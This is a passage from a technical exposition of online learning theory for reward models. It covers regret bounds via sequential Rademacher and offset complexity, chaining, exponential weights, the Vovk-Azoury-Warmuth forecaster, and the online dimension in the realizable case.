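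where s_t is the slope of the loss at ŷ_t and lies between −L and L. Let the adversary choose the slope directly instead of the label, and repeat the proof. Symmetrization now produces differences of two slopes, which lie between −2L and 2L, and the worst case is at one of these endpoints. A fixed sign times a random sign is again a random sign, which leaves

minimax regret / T ≤ 2L · R_T(F).

For scores between 0 and 1, absolute loss has L = 1 and squared loss has L = 2, though squared loss often allows much smaller regret because it is curved. Log loss has no finite L as a function of the predicted probability, since its slope is unbounded near 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, log loss is also a convex function of the reward difference r(A) − r(B), with a slope between −1 and 1, so L = 1 when the predictions are bounded reward differences.

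### Linear reward functions and gradient descent

Let F contain the functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with weight vectors of length at most D, and let inputs have length at most G. The best weight vector for given signs points in the direction of Σ_t ε_t x_t(ε), so

R_T(F, x) = (D/T) · average length of Σ_t ε_t x_t(ε) ≤ GD/√T.

The inequality holds because the cross terms average to zero, as in the calculation of fat_α for this class. With L = 1, the regret is therefore at most 2GD√T for any number of features.

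An adversary can attain R_T(F) = GD/√T with just two features by making each new input perpendicular to the sum of the signed inputs so far. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the sum then grows by G² per round, whichever way the coin lands.

Online gradient descent is an explicit algorithm for the same class. After each round it changes w_t to w_t − η g_t, where g_t is the gradient of the loss and η the step size, and shortens the result to length D if necessary. Under absolute loss, this adds ηx_t to the weights if the score was too low and subtracts it if the score was too high. For any competing weight vector u,

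|w_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |w_t − u|² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ + η²G².

By convexity, the regret relative to u is at most Σ_t ⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩. If w_1 = 0, adding up the inequalities shows that the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = D/(G√T), the bound is GD√T.

The bound for gradient descent thus has the same rate as the bound from R_T, with a constant half as large. For the linear class with D = ½, G = 1 and a constant ½ added so that scores lie between 0 and 1, the regret bound at T = 10,000 is 100 from R_T and 50 for gradient descent.

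### From the dimension to the regret

For absolute loss and functions with values in [−1, 1], Rakhlin and colleagues link the sequential measures in one chain:

The minimax regret divided by the number of rounds, T, is at least the sequential Rademacher complexity R_T and at most 2R_T. The sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale α, written fat_α, gives lower and upper bounds on R_T itself, with (1/(4√2)) · sup over α of α√(min(fat_α, T)/T) ≤ R_T ≤ inf over α of { 4α + (12/√T) ∫_α^1 √(fat_β · ln(2eT/β)) dβ }.

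The minimax regret per round is at least R_T because the adversary can follow the worst input tree and set each label to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. Every prediction in [−1, 1] then has an expected loss of exactly 1. The loss of f on round t is 1 − y_t f(x_t), so the expected total regret is the expected value of max_f Σ_t y_t f(x_t), which is T · R_T for this tree.

A shattered tree gives the lower bound on R_T. If F α-shatters a tree of depth T, then for every path some f in F is at least α/2 above or below the witness value at each node, on the side given by the sign. The witness terms average to zero over the random signs, so R_T ≥ α/2. If the deepest shattered tree has depth d < T, the adversary walks down it as in the agnostic lower bound for binary classes, spending about T/d rounds at each node. At each node, one sign outnumbers the other by chance, by an amount of order √(T/d).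 The d nodes contribute αd√(T/d) = α√(dT), up to a constant, or α√(d/T) per round.

For a finite class of N functions with values in [−1, 1], R_T is at most √(2 ln N / T). For an infinite class, we can use a sequential α-cover of size N instead, which gives R_T ≤ α + √(2 ln N / T). But using a single scale α can make the bound loose. For example, suppose the reward depends on one feature in [0, 1], and changing the feature by δ changes the reward by at most δ. Then ln N is of order 1/α, so the best single scale is of order T^(−1/3), and the regret bound grows like T^(2/3).

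*Chaining* gives a better bound by approximating each function in stages. It starts from a coarse cover, and each later stage corrects the approximation with a cover twice as fine. A correction at scale δ has size of order δ, so picking the best of N corrections adds only about δ√(ln N / T) to the complexity. Summing over the stages leads to the *entropy integral*

R_T ≤ inf over α of { 4α + (12/√T) ∫_α^1 √(ln N_2(δ, F, T)) dδ }.

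For the functions of one feature, the integrand is of order 1/√δ and its integral is finite even with α = 0, so the regret bound improves from T^(2/3) to √T. Bounding the covering numbers in terms of fat_α gives the last expression in the chain.

These bounds describe the growth of the regret better than its size. For the ramps with slope 10 and T = 10,000, the last expression exceeds 1.3 per round, although always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. A direct argument gives a much smaller bound. Every ramp is within 0.001 of some ramp in a grid of 5,000, so a learner that treats the ramps in the grid as experts has regret at most 0.001 · T + √(½ T ln 5,000), which is about 216, or about 0.02 per round.

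### Which classes are learnable?

For absolute loss and functions with values in [−1, 1], Rakhlin and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent:

1. F is online learnable, so the minimax regret per round tends to zero.
2. R_T(F) tends to zero as T grows.
3. fat_α(F) is finite for every α > 0.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because the minimax regret per round lies between R_T and 2R_T.

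If fat_α is infinite for some α, then F shatters trees of every depth at that scale, so R_T never falls below α/2, however much feedback the learner receives.

Conversely, suppose fat_α is finite at every scale, and choose a target τ for the regret per round. Set α = τ/16 in the last expression of the chain. The term 2 · 4α equals τ/2. In the integral, every β is at least α, so fat_β is at most fat_α and the remaining term is at most

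(24/√T) · √(fat_α · ln(2eT/α)).

With α fixed, this tends to zero and eventually falls below τ/2. The regret per round is then at most τ.

Thresholds fail the test, while ramps of any finite slope pass. The class of all functions with values 0.499 and 0.501 also fails, but this has no practical consequences because always predicting 0.5 keeps the regret per round at or below 0.001. The scale at which the dimension becomes infinite therefore matters as much as whether a class passes.

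### Removing the logarithms

The chain contains the factor ln(2eT/β), which grows with the horizon. Block and colleagues removed it, using the fractional covers described earlier, and proved that, up to a universal constant,

minimax regret / T ≤ inf over α of { α + (1/√T) ∫_α^1 √(fat_δ) dδ }.

The covering bound (C/δ)^(3·fat_{cδ}) does not depend on T, but it leaves a factor of ln(1/δ) under the square root. A bound on the size of a fractional cover avoids this factor. It is a product over scales, with one term C^(i·fat) for the dimension at scale c·2^i·δ, so its logarithm is a sum of terms proportional to i · fat_{c·2^i·δ}. When the square root of each term is integrated over δ, the change of scale contributes a factor of 2^(−i). The weights √i · 2^(−i) have a finite sum, so they add only a constant factor to the bound.

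If fat_δ grows no faster than 1/δ^p for some p < 2, the integral also bounds R_T from below, up to constants that depend on the class only through its growth rate. For binary classes it recovers the optimal rate of Alon and colleagues. More generally, the growth of the dimension determines the growth of the regret:

| Growth of fat_α as α shrinks | Minimax regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| like ln(1/α) | √T | ramps |
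| like 1/α | √T | smooth functions of one feature |
| like 1/α² | √T, but the integral adds a factor ln T | linear functions, Euclidean norm |
| like 1/α⁴ | T^(3/4) | linear functions, weights with bounded ℓ₄ norm |

For Euclidean linear functions, the direct calculation gives √T without the logarithm, so even the improved integral is not always the best tool.

Block and colleagues also sharpened the *contraction inequality*, which bounds the complexity of a class after every prediction passes through a fixed L-Lipschitz function φ. For independent data, the complexity grows by at most a factor of L. For sequential complexity, Rakhlin and colleagues had proved

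R_T(φ∘F) ≤ 8L · (1 + 4√2 · ln^{3/2}(eT²)) · R_T(F),

provided that R_T(F) ≥ 1/T. At T = 10,000 the factor in front of R_T(F) is about 3,900 · L.

The bound 2L · R_T(F) avoids this factor for convex losses, but some reward models need contraction. For example, squared loss applied to a Bradley-Terry probability is not convex in the reward difference. For classes with p < 2, Block and colleagues replace the factor of 3,900 with a constant that does not depend on T. Applying φ to every tree in a fractional cover of F gives a fractional cover of φ∘F at L times the scale, so the entropy integral grows by at most a factor of L. Their result concerns the worst input tree, and they leave open whether a similar inequality holds for each given tree.

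### From existence to an algorithm

The minimax proof shows that a good learner exists but does not construct one. Once the proof swaps the order of moves, the learner predicts knowing the distribution p_t, which it does not know in a real stream.

In principle, the learner could find its best move by minimizing the worst-case sum of the current loss and the value of the remaining game. But this value is itself a long chain of maxima and minima. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012), in *Relax and Randomize*, turn upper bounds on the value into algorithms. The learner replaces the value of the remaining game with a *relaxation*, a bound Rel_t that it can compute from the data so far. Two conditions suffice:

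- At the end, Rel_T is at least −min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t).
- For every input x_t, some prediction ŷ_t ensures ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) + Rel_t ≤ Rel_{t−1} for every label y_t.

Adding up the second condition over all rounds shows that the regret is at most Rel_0, which the learner knows before the stream begins.

Linear functions are simple enough to check by hand. Let S_t be the sum of the gradients through round t, and set

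Rel_t = D · √(|S_t|² + G²(T − t)).

The second term under the root allows for the T − t gradients still to come, as if each were perpendicular to the sum before it. The learner predicts with

w_t = −D · S_{t−1} / √(|S_{t−1}|² + G²(T − t + 1)).

The second condition follows from the inequality √(a + b) ≤ √a + b/(2√a), with ⟨w_t, g_t⟩ as the loss. The resulting learner is a form of gradient descent with a changing step size, and its regret is at most Rel_0 = GD√T. The coin-tossing adversary with perpendicular inputs forces the same regret under absolute loss, so no learner can improve on this bound for linear functions with at least two features.

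An earlier version of the work, *Relax and Localize* (2012), contains a relaxation for binary classes with finite Littlestone dimension. With labels +1 and −1, it reads

Rel_t = (1/λ) ln Σ_σ g(Ldim(F_σ), T − t) · exp(−λ L_t(σ)) + (λ/2)(T − t).

The sum runs over all labellings σ that F can give to the inputs so far. L_t(σ) is the total loss of σ, F_σ is the set of functions that agree with it, and λ is a tuning parameter. The factor g(d, n) = Σ_{i≤d} C(n, i) bounds the number of prediction trees needed for n more rounds. A labelling gets more weight if its loss so far is low and if many continuations are still possible. The learner chooses its average prediction so that the worst-case sum of loss and relaxation is the same for both labels. With the best λ, the regret is at most √(2T ln g(Ldim(F), T)). Each mistake adds 2 to the loss in this coding, so the bound in mistakes is half as large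 and essentially matches that of Ben-David and colleagues.

The resulting rule is explicit but not necessarily practical, because the learner must list labellings and compute Littlestone dimensions. The generic algorithm for real-valued predictions has a similar drawback. Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, describes such algorithms as not tractable in general.

*Relax and Randomize* also derives methods that need less computation from a "random play out", in which the learner simulates the remaining rounds at random and uses them to choose its prediction. The framework covers an older algorithm, Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the past losses and predicts with the function with the smallest total.

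### Rewards that are shares of approving raters

Suppose each type of rater p approves or rejects every answer according to a binary function c_p, and the reward of an answer is the share of raters who approve it. If the distribution μ describes how common each type is, the reward is

h_μ(x) = probability that c_p(x) = 1 when p is drawn from μ.

Even two types of rater allow infinitely many reward functions, one for each mixture. Anderson and Benedikt (2025), in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects*, prove that if any class of binary functions is online learnable in the agnostic case, so is the class of averages of its functions.

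The class of mixtures has the same sequential Rademacher complexity, R_T, as the class of single types. For any path of signs, Σ_t ε_t h_μ(x_t) is the average over raters of Σ_t ε_t c_p(x_t). An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best mixture correlates with the signs no better than the best single type. With 1,024 types and T = 10,000, for example, R_T is at most ½√(2 ln 1,024 / T), or about 0.019, for the class of all their mixtures.

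Anderson and Benedikt also show that, unlike in the agnostic case, online learnability can be lost in the *dual* class of averages when the feedback is exactly realizable. In the rating example, the functions in this class take a type of rater as input and return the share of randomly drawn answers that this type approves.

The choice of loss matters if each round reveals only one rater's vote and not the share of raters who approve. When 60% of raters approve an answer, predicting 0.6 gives an expected absolute loss of 0.48, but predicting 1 gives only 0.4. Absolute loss therefore favours predicting the majority verdict over the share. Expected squared loss is smallest at 0.6, so a developer who wants to estimate the share from single votes should use squared loss. Its Lipschitz constant of 2 raises the general per-round regret bound from 2R_T to 4R_T.

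## How fast can regret grow under squared loss?

Under absolute loss, regret grows at least as fast as √T whenever F contains two functions that differ at some input. The adversary sets the labels by coin toss, and the chance imbalance in the tosses gives one of the two functions an advantage over the learner. Most of this advantage disappears under squared loss.

### What curvature does to a coin-tossing adversary

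Let F contain two constant reward functions, 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ, and let each label be 0 or 1 by a fair coin. The learner always predicts 0.5. Write S for the number of ones minus the number of zeros after T rounds. The learner's regret is

- δ|S| under absolute loss;
- δ|S| − δ²T under squared loss.

The average of |S| is about 0.8√T, or 80 for T = 10,000. With δ = 0.1, the expected regret is 8 under absolute loss and −92 under squared loss. Under squared loss, the adversary would do better with two functions that lie closer together, but even the best choice, δ = 0.004, gives an expected regret of only 0.16. Choosing the best δ for a longer horizon also gives 0.16.

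The term δ²T comes from the curvature of the loss. A function that differs from the mean label by δ incurs a penalty of δ² in every round, regardless of the coin flips, while its gain from the flips grows only like √T.

### Offset Rademacher complexity

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, build this penalty into the complexity measure. For labels and functions with values in [0, 1], the *offset Rademacher complexity* is

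Off_T(F) = max over x and μ of the average over ε of max over f in F of Σ_t [ 2ε_t (f(x_t(ε)) − μ_t(ε)) − (f(x_t(ε)) − μ_t(ε))² ].

Here x is an input tree, and μ is a tree of mean labels in [0, 1]. Unlike R_T, this quantity is a total over all T rounds. Without the squared term, the μ_t terms would average to zero and the expression would equal 2T · R_T(F).

The minimax regret is at most Off_T(F). The proof starts like the one for R_T, with the swap after which the adversary announces the distribution p_t of the label before the learner predicts. Under squared loss, the learner's best prediction is the mean μ_t of p_t, and for any f

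(μ_t − y_t)² − (f(x_t) − y_t)² = 2(y_t − μ_t)(f(x_t) − μ_t) − (f(x_t) − μ_t)².

At this point, the general proof replaces the learner's best prediction with f(x_t). That discards the last term, because the expected squared loss of f(x_t) exceeds that of μ_t by exactly (f(x_t) − μ_t)². This proof keeps that term. Symmetrization then replaces y_t − μ_t with the difference of two labels drawn from p_t, multiplied by a random sign. The absolute difference is at most 1, and setting it to 1, the worst case, gives the formula.

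A lower bound has the same form, but with ½ε_t in place of 2ε_t and μ confined to the middle half of the range. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) conclude in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* that the two bounds match up to a constant for squared loss.

For a class of N functions, Off_T is at most 2 ln N, regardless of the horizon T. To see this, fix one f and write z_t for f(x_t) − μ_t. The average of exp(ε_t z_t) over the two signs is at most exp(z_t²/2), so the average of exp(½(2ε_t z_t − z_t²)) is at most 1. Multiplying over all rounds shows that the exponential of half the sum for f also has an average of at most 1. Adding these averages over the N functions gives at most N, and taking logarithms bounds the average of the largest sum by 2 ln N.

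### Rates for infinite classes

For an infinite class, Rakhlin and Sridharan combine this finite bound with chaining. They choose a critical scale γ and take a cover of F at that scale. Finding the right member of the cover costs only its entropy, while the finer corrections cost as much as they would under absolute loss. With N₂ for the sequential covering number in root mean square, and constants left out, the regret is at most

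ln N₂(γ) + ρT + √T ∫_ρ^γ √(ln N₂(δ)) dδ,

for any ρ below γ. Suppose the sequential entropy at scale β grows like β^(−p). If p < 2, the integral stays finite as ρ goes to 0, and the bound becomes γ^(−p) + √T · γ^(1−p/2). The two terms are equal at γ = T^(−1/(p+2)), which gives a regret of T^(p/(p+2)). If p > 2, the finest scales dominate the integral, γ no longer matters, and the best ρ is T^(−1/p). The per-round regret is therefore of order

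- T^(−2/(2+p)) for p < 2;
- T^(−1/p) for p > 2,

with an extra factor ln T at p = 2.

| Sequential entropy at scale β | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| ln N (finite class) | √(T ln N) | ln N |
| d ln(1/β) (d parameters) | √(dT) | d ln T |
| 1/β | √T | T^(1/3) |
| 1/β² | √T, up to logarithms | √T, up to logarithms |
| 1/β⁴ | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |

Chaining matters here as well as curvature. An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk replaces F with a single finite grid at scale β and combines its members. With arbitrary labels, a prediction error of β can add regret of order β per round, so the total is βT + β^(−p), and the best choice of β gives T^(p/(p+1)). For p = 1 and a million rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 100 from chaining, ignoring constants.

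Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the improvement extends to the loss |ŷ − y|^q for other powers q > 1. For q between 1 and 2 and p < 2, the rate in T is the same as for squared loss, with a constant that grows as q approaches 1. For q > 2, the loss is flatter near its minimum, and their upper bound on regret per round for p < 2 is T^(−q/(2(q−1)+p)), up to logarithmic factors. With q = 4 and p = 1, the exponent is −4/7, compared with −2/3 for squared loss.

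### Why the advantage ends at p = 2

The two uses of a shattered tree that gave the lower bounds on R_T also explain the change. Let fat_α be of order α^(−p).

If the adversary visits each node once, it needs a tree of depth T, which exists at scale α = T^(−1/p). The gain per round is of order α and the penalty only of order α², so the regret is of order T^(1−1/p).

If the adversary instead uses a shallower tree at a coarser scale α and stays at each node for many rounds, its total gain is about α√(T · fat_α), as under absolute loss, but the penalty of α²T is no longer negligible. Balancing the gain against the penalty gives α = T^(−1/(p+2)) and regret of order T^(p/(p+2)).

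The two strategies are equally damaging at p = 2. When p is below 2, long stays at a few nodes do more harm, and the penalty limits them. When p is above 2, single visits do more harm, and the penalty hardly affects them. A learner facing such a rich class can treat squared loss as linear and still attain the best rate. Rakhlin and Sridharan nevertheless consider the geometric reason for the change at p = 2 unexplained.

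### Lower bounds for every class

For p > 2, Rakhlin and Sridharan proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for every class with the given entropy. For p < 2, they proved only that some slightly modified class with the same entropy growth has regret of order T^(p/(p+2)), so a particular set of reward functions could still have had slower-growing regret.

The obstacle was the definition of shattering, which requires a function to be at least α/2 from the witness value but sets no upper limit on this distance. Suppose the adversary stays at a node for 100 rounds, so that one sign outnumbers the other by about 8. A function at distance D from the witness value then contributes about 16D − 100D² to the offset sum, which is 0.55 for D = 0.05 but −17 for D = 0.5. The lower bound is therefore vacuous if the functions that realize the paths are far from the witness values.

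Jia and colleagues solve this with their gapped dimension, which keeps each function within β of a target value. When the two targets at a node are close together, the penalty stays small. The gapped dimension must also be large whenever the entropy is large. For functions with values in [−1, 1], Jia and colleagues prove that

sequential entropy at scale α + β ≤ (gapped dimension at scales α and β) · ln(2eT/β),

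where the entropy refers to covers that are accurate in every round. The proof follows the recursion that bounds covering numbers by fat_α. It follows that every bounded class whose entropy grows at least like α^(−p) has minimax regret of at least order T^(p/(p+2)), up to logarithms. The gapped dimension is also never much smaller than the usual one, since fat at scale 3(α + β) is at most 4d · ln(12d/β), where d is the gapped dimension at scales α and β.

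A remaining weakness is that the proof lets labels range more widely than the functions in F, for instance over [−2, 2] when the functions have values in [−1, 1]. The 2014 lower bound has the same weakness, and Jia and colleagues know of no general technique that avoids it. The lower bound is therefore strong evidence, but does not strictly apply, for a reward model whose scores cover the raters' whole scale.

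### Rewards that depend on several features

Suppose the reward depends on d features, each between 0 and 1, and changes by at most δ if no feature changes by more than δ. These are the Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional cube. A grid with spacing β has about β^(−d) points, and the value at each point is nearly free given its neighbours, so the entropy is of order β^(−d) and p = d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

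| Features d | Squared loss, regret per round at T = 1,000,000 | Absolute loss, same horizon | Rounds for 0.01 under squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10³ |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10²⁰ |

With ten features, the regret guarantee after a million ratings is no better than that of a learner that always predicts 0.5. That learner's squared loss is at most 0.25 in every round, so its regret per round is also at most 0.25.

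Stronger assumptions about F help more than additional data. If the reward function has s bounded derivatives, p falls from d to d/s. With ten features and five derivatives, p = 2 and the scale is 0.001. Sparsity also helps. For mixtures of at most s out of M fixed criteria, Rakhlin and Sridharan obtain a cover of size (eM/s)^s · β^(−s), and regret is of order s ln(M/s), up to a factor logarithmic in T.

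Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the rates under squared loss are the same for adversarial and independent data whenever the sequential entropy grows like its counterpart for independent data. This condition holds for Lipschitz functions but not for thresholds, so the slow rates for Lipschitz functions in high dimensions are not due to adversarial data.

### Exponential weights for a finite class

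The obvious strategy of refitting after each round and predicting with the function that has the smallest loss so far can fail badly. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example where the functions are the constants 0 and 1, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and ties are broken in favour of 0. The refitted function is wrong in every round, although either constant is right in half of them.

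The *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) remedy is the exponential weights algorithm. For N functions with scores in [0, 1], it works as follows:

1. Give every function weight 1.
2. When x_t arrives, predict the weighted average of the scores f(x_t).
3. When y_t arrives, multiply the weight of each f by exp(−½(f(x_t) − y_t)²).

On the alternating labels, the algorithm predicts 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.62 in even rounds. Its average loss is 0.32, which is less than the average loss of 0.5 for either constant predictor.

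The regret is at most 2 ln N on every sequence. Because exp(−½(z − y)²) is concave in z when z and y lie in [0, 1], each round multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−½(ŷ_t − y_t)²). The total weight starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N times the exponential of minus half the learner's cumulative loss. It is also at least the weight of the best function, which is the exponential of minus half that function's cumulative loss. Comparing the logarithms of these upper and lower bounds gives the regret bound.

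Averaging makes the learner improper. A proper variant draws one function at random in proportion to the weights, but its general guarantee is only of order √(T ln N) because a random draw does not benefit from the curvature of squared loss. For example, if the constants 0 and 1 have equal weight, the average prediction has squared loss 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1, while a random draw has expected loss 0.5.

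For the ramps with slope 10 and T = 10,000, we can use a grid of 50,000 ramps. Every ramp is within 0.0001 of one in the grid, so the approximation adds at most 2 to the regret. The weights add at most 21.6, so the regret is at most about 24. The same approach with 5,000 ramps gave a bound of 216 under absolute loss.

### The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster for linear functions

For a weighted sum of d features, the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster attains regret of order d ln T. It keeps a d × d matrix A, which starts at λ times the identity matrix for some λ > 0, and a vector b, which starts at 0. Labels are scores minus 0.5. In each round the forecaster does the following:

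1. When x_t arrives, add x_t x_tᵀ to A.
2. Predict x_tᵀ A⁻¹ b, cut off at the ends of the range.
3. When y_t arrives, add y_t x_t to b.

Ordinary ridge regression adds x_t x_tᵀ only after the prediction. Adding it beforehand pulls the prediction towards 0, most strongly when x_t differs from earlier inputs. Suppose λ = 1 and there is one feature, which always equals 1. If the first label is 0.3, the second prediction is 0.3/3 = 0.1, whereas ridge regression would predict 0.3/2 = 0.15.

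Rakhlin and Sridharan derive the forecaster from a relaxation of the offset complexity. For inputs of length at most 1, their bound on the regret against weights w is about λ|w|² + d ln(T/(λd)). With 20 features, λ = 1 and weights of length at most ½, this is about 124 at T = 10,000 and 217 at a million rounds. The slope of the loss is at most 2 here, so online gradient descent guarantees regret of at most 100 and 1,000 respectively. The logarithmic bound uses the curvature of the loss but grows with the number of features, while the gradient descent bound relies on the limit on the length of the weights. With 2,000 features, the logarithmic bound at a million rounds is about 12,400, so gradient descent has the better guarantee.

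The offset complexity yields a forecaster with the optimal rates for any class, but computing its predictions is generally infeasible for richer classes. *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (Gaillard and Gerchinovitz, 2015) gives the first explicit algorithm with optimal rates for smooth functions, and a reasonably efficient version that loses a logarithmic factor. *Minimax-optimal and Locally-adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression* (2024) reaches optimal regret for such functions with a tree-based method that needs no tuning. But *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) notes that efficient algorithms are known only for specific function classes.

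### From regret to estimation error

Regret compares losses on noisy labels, but a developer wants predictions close to the raters' mean score. If the labels are realizable in the mean, squared loss connects the two. Let f* be the function in F that gives the mean, and write y_t = f*(x_t) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t averages to zero given the past, the input and the prediction. Expanding the squares gives

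(ŷ_t − f*(x_t))² = (ŷ_t − y_t)² − (f*(x_t) − y_t)² + 2ξ_t (ŷ_t − f*(x_t)).

Summed over all rounds, the first two terms on the right are the learner's loss minus that of f*, which is at most the regret. Each noise term averages to zero because the learner fixes ŷ_t before the noise appears. Hence

expected Σ_t (ŷ_t − f*(x_t))² ≤ expected regret.

The result allows adversarial inputs, whereas classical regression theory assumes fixed or independent ones. The argument needs the condition on the noise, so it fails if raters see the predicted score and drift towards it, which makes their mean rating depend on ŷ_t.

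With 1,000 candidate functions, exponential weights have regret of at most 13.8, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most 13.8 for any horizon. Over 10,000 rounds, the root mean square error is at most 0.037. As with a mistake bound, but for noisy scores, the prediction is off by 0.1 or more in at most 1,382 rounds on average, however long the stream.

A bound that holds with high probability needs control of the noise terms. Labels in [0, 1] have variance at most ¼, so the variance of each noise term is at most (ŷ_t − f*(x_t))². The total noise is therefore typically no larger than the square root of the sum of squared errors. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, make this precise with Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for martingales. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

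Σ_t (ŷ_t − f*(x_t))² ≤ 2 · (regret bound) + 16 ln(2/δ).

Their learner draws part of each input at random, and they average the squared errors over that draw. For the 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the right side is about 87, and the root mean square error over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.093. Foster and Rakhlin use such estimates to choose actions. They point out that a learner designed for realizable labels may satisfy an estimation bound directly, even if it does not have low regret on arbitrary labels.

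If no function in F gives the true mean m_t exactly, the same expansion shows that for every f in F,

expected Σ_t (ŷ_t − m_t)² ≤ expected regret + expected Σ_t (f(x_t) − m_t)².

A class whose best function is always within 0.05 of the mean thus adds at most 0.0025 per round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the 13.8 from the regret.

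## What changes if some reward function fits the stream exactly?

If some reward function in F fits every label exactly, the adversary can't add random noise to the labels. Suppose F consists of the constant reward functions 0.4 and 0.6. Random labels force regret of order √T under absolute loss, but if one of the two functions produces every label exactly, the learner can identify it from the first label and make no further errors. Even if F contains every constant between 0 and 1, a learner that first predicts 0.5 can keep its total loss to at most 0.5, however long the stream.

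In the exactly realizable case, the best function in F has zero loss, so regret equals the learner's total loss. This loss is finite even for many infinite classes, whereas with arbitrary labels regret stays bounded only in special cases, such as a finite class under squared loss.

Reward feedback comes close to an exact fit when a fixed rule computes the scores, such as the share of unit tests a program passes or the output of an older reward model that a developer wants to copy. The rule must also belong to F, which a developer can rarely guarantee. Human ratings are too noisy to fit exactly. Comparisons do not fit exactly either, because a Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

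### From counting errors to adding them up

The real-valued version of Littlestone's algorithm errs by α or more in at most fat_α rounds, but its rule is built for one α. A total loss involves errors of every size. For absolute loss it equals

∫_0^1 (number of rounds with error above δ) dδ.

If one learner kept this number below fat_δ at every scale δ, its total loss would be at most αT + ∫_α^1 fat_δ dδ for every α. The αT term covers the errors smaller than α. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021) proves that a learner can attain the smallest of these bounds, up to powers of ln T. For the ramps with slope 10, the integral is less than 5 even with α = 0, whereas regret with arbitrary labels grows like √T.

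The gain shrinks for richer classes. If fat_α grows like α^(−p) with p > 1, the best α is T^(−1/p) and the total is of order T^(1−1/p), up to logarithms. This is better than √T for p < 2, but for p ≥ 2 it is the same rate as for arbitrary labels under absolute loss.

Their learner is proper, but it has to randomize. For example, the functions that equal 1 at a single whole number and 0 elsewhere form a class of Littlestone dimension 1. A deterministic proper learner must choose one of these functions in each round, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round by presenting the number where that function equals 1 and giving the label 0. An improper learner can predict 0 until the label 1 appears.

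Daskalakis and Golowich also show that no bound based on fat_α alone can be much better, because for any given limit on fat_α some class nearly attains the corresponding loss. Particular classes can still be far easier. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, give an example from earlier work. Suppose the inputs fall into 20 groups and a reward function is a string of 20 bits b_0, …, b_19. Its score for an input in group j is

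¾ b_j + ⅛ Σ_k b_k 2^(−k).

The second term is always less than ¼, so the score is at least 0.75 if b_j = 1 and below 0.25 if b_j = 0. An adversary can choose the 20 bits freely, one group at a time, and fat_α is 20 at α = ½. However, the second term encodes the whole string. One exact label therefore identifies the function, and the total loss is at most 0.5. The inequalities in the definition of fat_α ignore this information. (Rounding the scores to two decimals would destroy most of it.)

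### The online dimension

Attias and colleagues replace the inequalities with exact values. In a *scaled Littlestone tree*, each node holds an input, and its two branches carry labels s₀ and s₁. The *gap* at the node is γ = ℓ(s₀, s₁), which may differ from node to node. For every path, some function in F must give each input exactly the label of the branch taken. The *online dimension* is

D(F) = sup over trees of inf over paths of the sum of the gaps along the path.

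For binary classes under absolute loss, D(F) is the Littlestone dimension. In the 20-bit example, D(F) is less than 1 because only one function remains after the root and all later gaps are 0.

For absolute loss, Attias and colleagues prove that the optimal total loss lies between D(F)/2 and D(F). For the lower bound, the adversary walks down a tree that nearly attains D(F) and picks each branch by coin toss. At each node, the triangle inequality implies that the distances from any prediction to s₀ and s₁ add up to at least γ, so the expected loss is at least γ/2.

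For the upper bound, let V be the version space, that is, the set of functions that agree with all labels so far. Write V_y for the functions in V with value y at the new input. If y and y′ are two possible labels, joining the trees of V_y and V_y′ under a new root gives

D(V) ≥ ℓ(y, y′) + min(D(V_y), D(V_y′)).

Let the learner predict the label ŷ for which D(V_ŷ) is largest. Whatever label y then arrives, the inequality becomes D(V_y) ≤ D(V) − ℓ(ŷ, y), so the dimension falls by at least the loss just incurred. It starts at D(F) and cannot become negative. This is the Standard Optimal Algorithm with losses in place of mistakes. (If no label attains the largest value, the learner takes one that nearly does and loses an arbitrarily small extra amount.)

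The ramps with slope 10 show how to compute D. A score strictly between 0 and 1 reveals θ, so an adversary who wants to prolong the game uses only the labels 0 and 1. At input x, the label 0 means θ ≥ x and the label 1 means θ ≤ x − 0.1. Each branching has gap 1, removes a stretch of length 0.1 from the interval for θ and halves the rest. Three branchings shrink the interval's length from 1 to 0.45, then 0.175, then 0.0375. The remaining ramps differ by at most 0.375 at any input, so one last branching can have a gap of that size. This gives D = 3 + 0.375 = 3.375, and the optimal total absolute error for an endless stream lies between about 1.7 and 3.4.

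The adversary's argument extends to losses with an approximate triangle inequality,

ℓ(y₁, y₂) ≤ c · (ℓ(y₁, y₃) + ℓ(y₂, y₃)),

for symmetric losses with ℓ(y, y) = 0. The expected loss at a node is then at least γ/(2c), so D still gives the optimal loss up to a constant. Absolute loss has c = 1, squared loss has c = 2, and |y − y′|^q has c = 2^(q−1). Without such an inequality, a prediction between two labels may be cheap even though the labels are far apart, and D can greatly overstate the loss. Log loss has this defect. It is infinite between 0 and 1, but a prediction of 0.5 costs only 0.69 whichever label arrives.

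### The entropy potential

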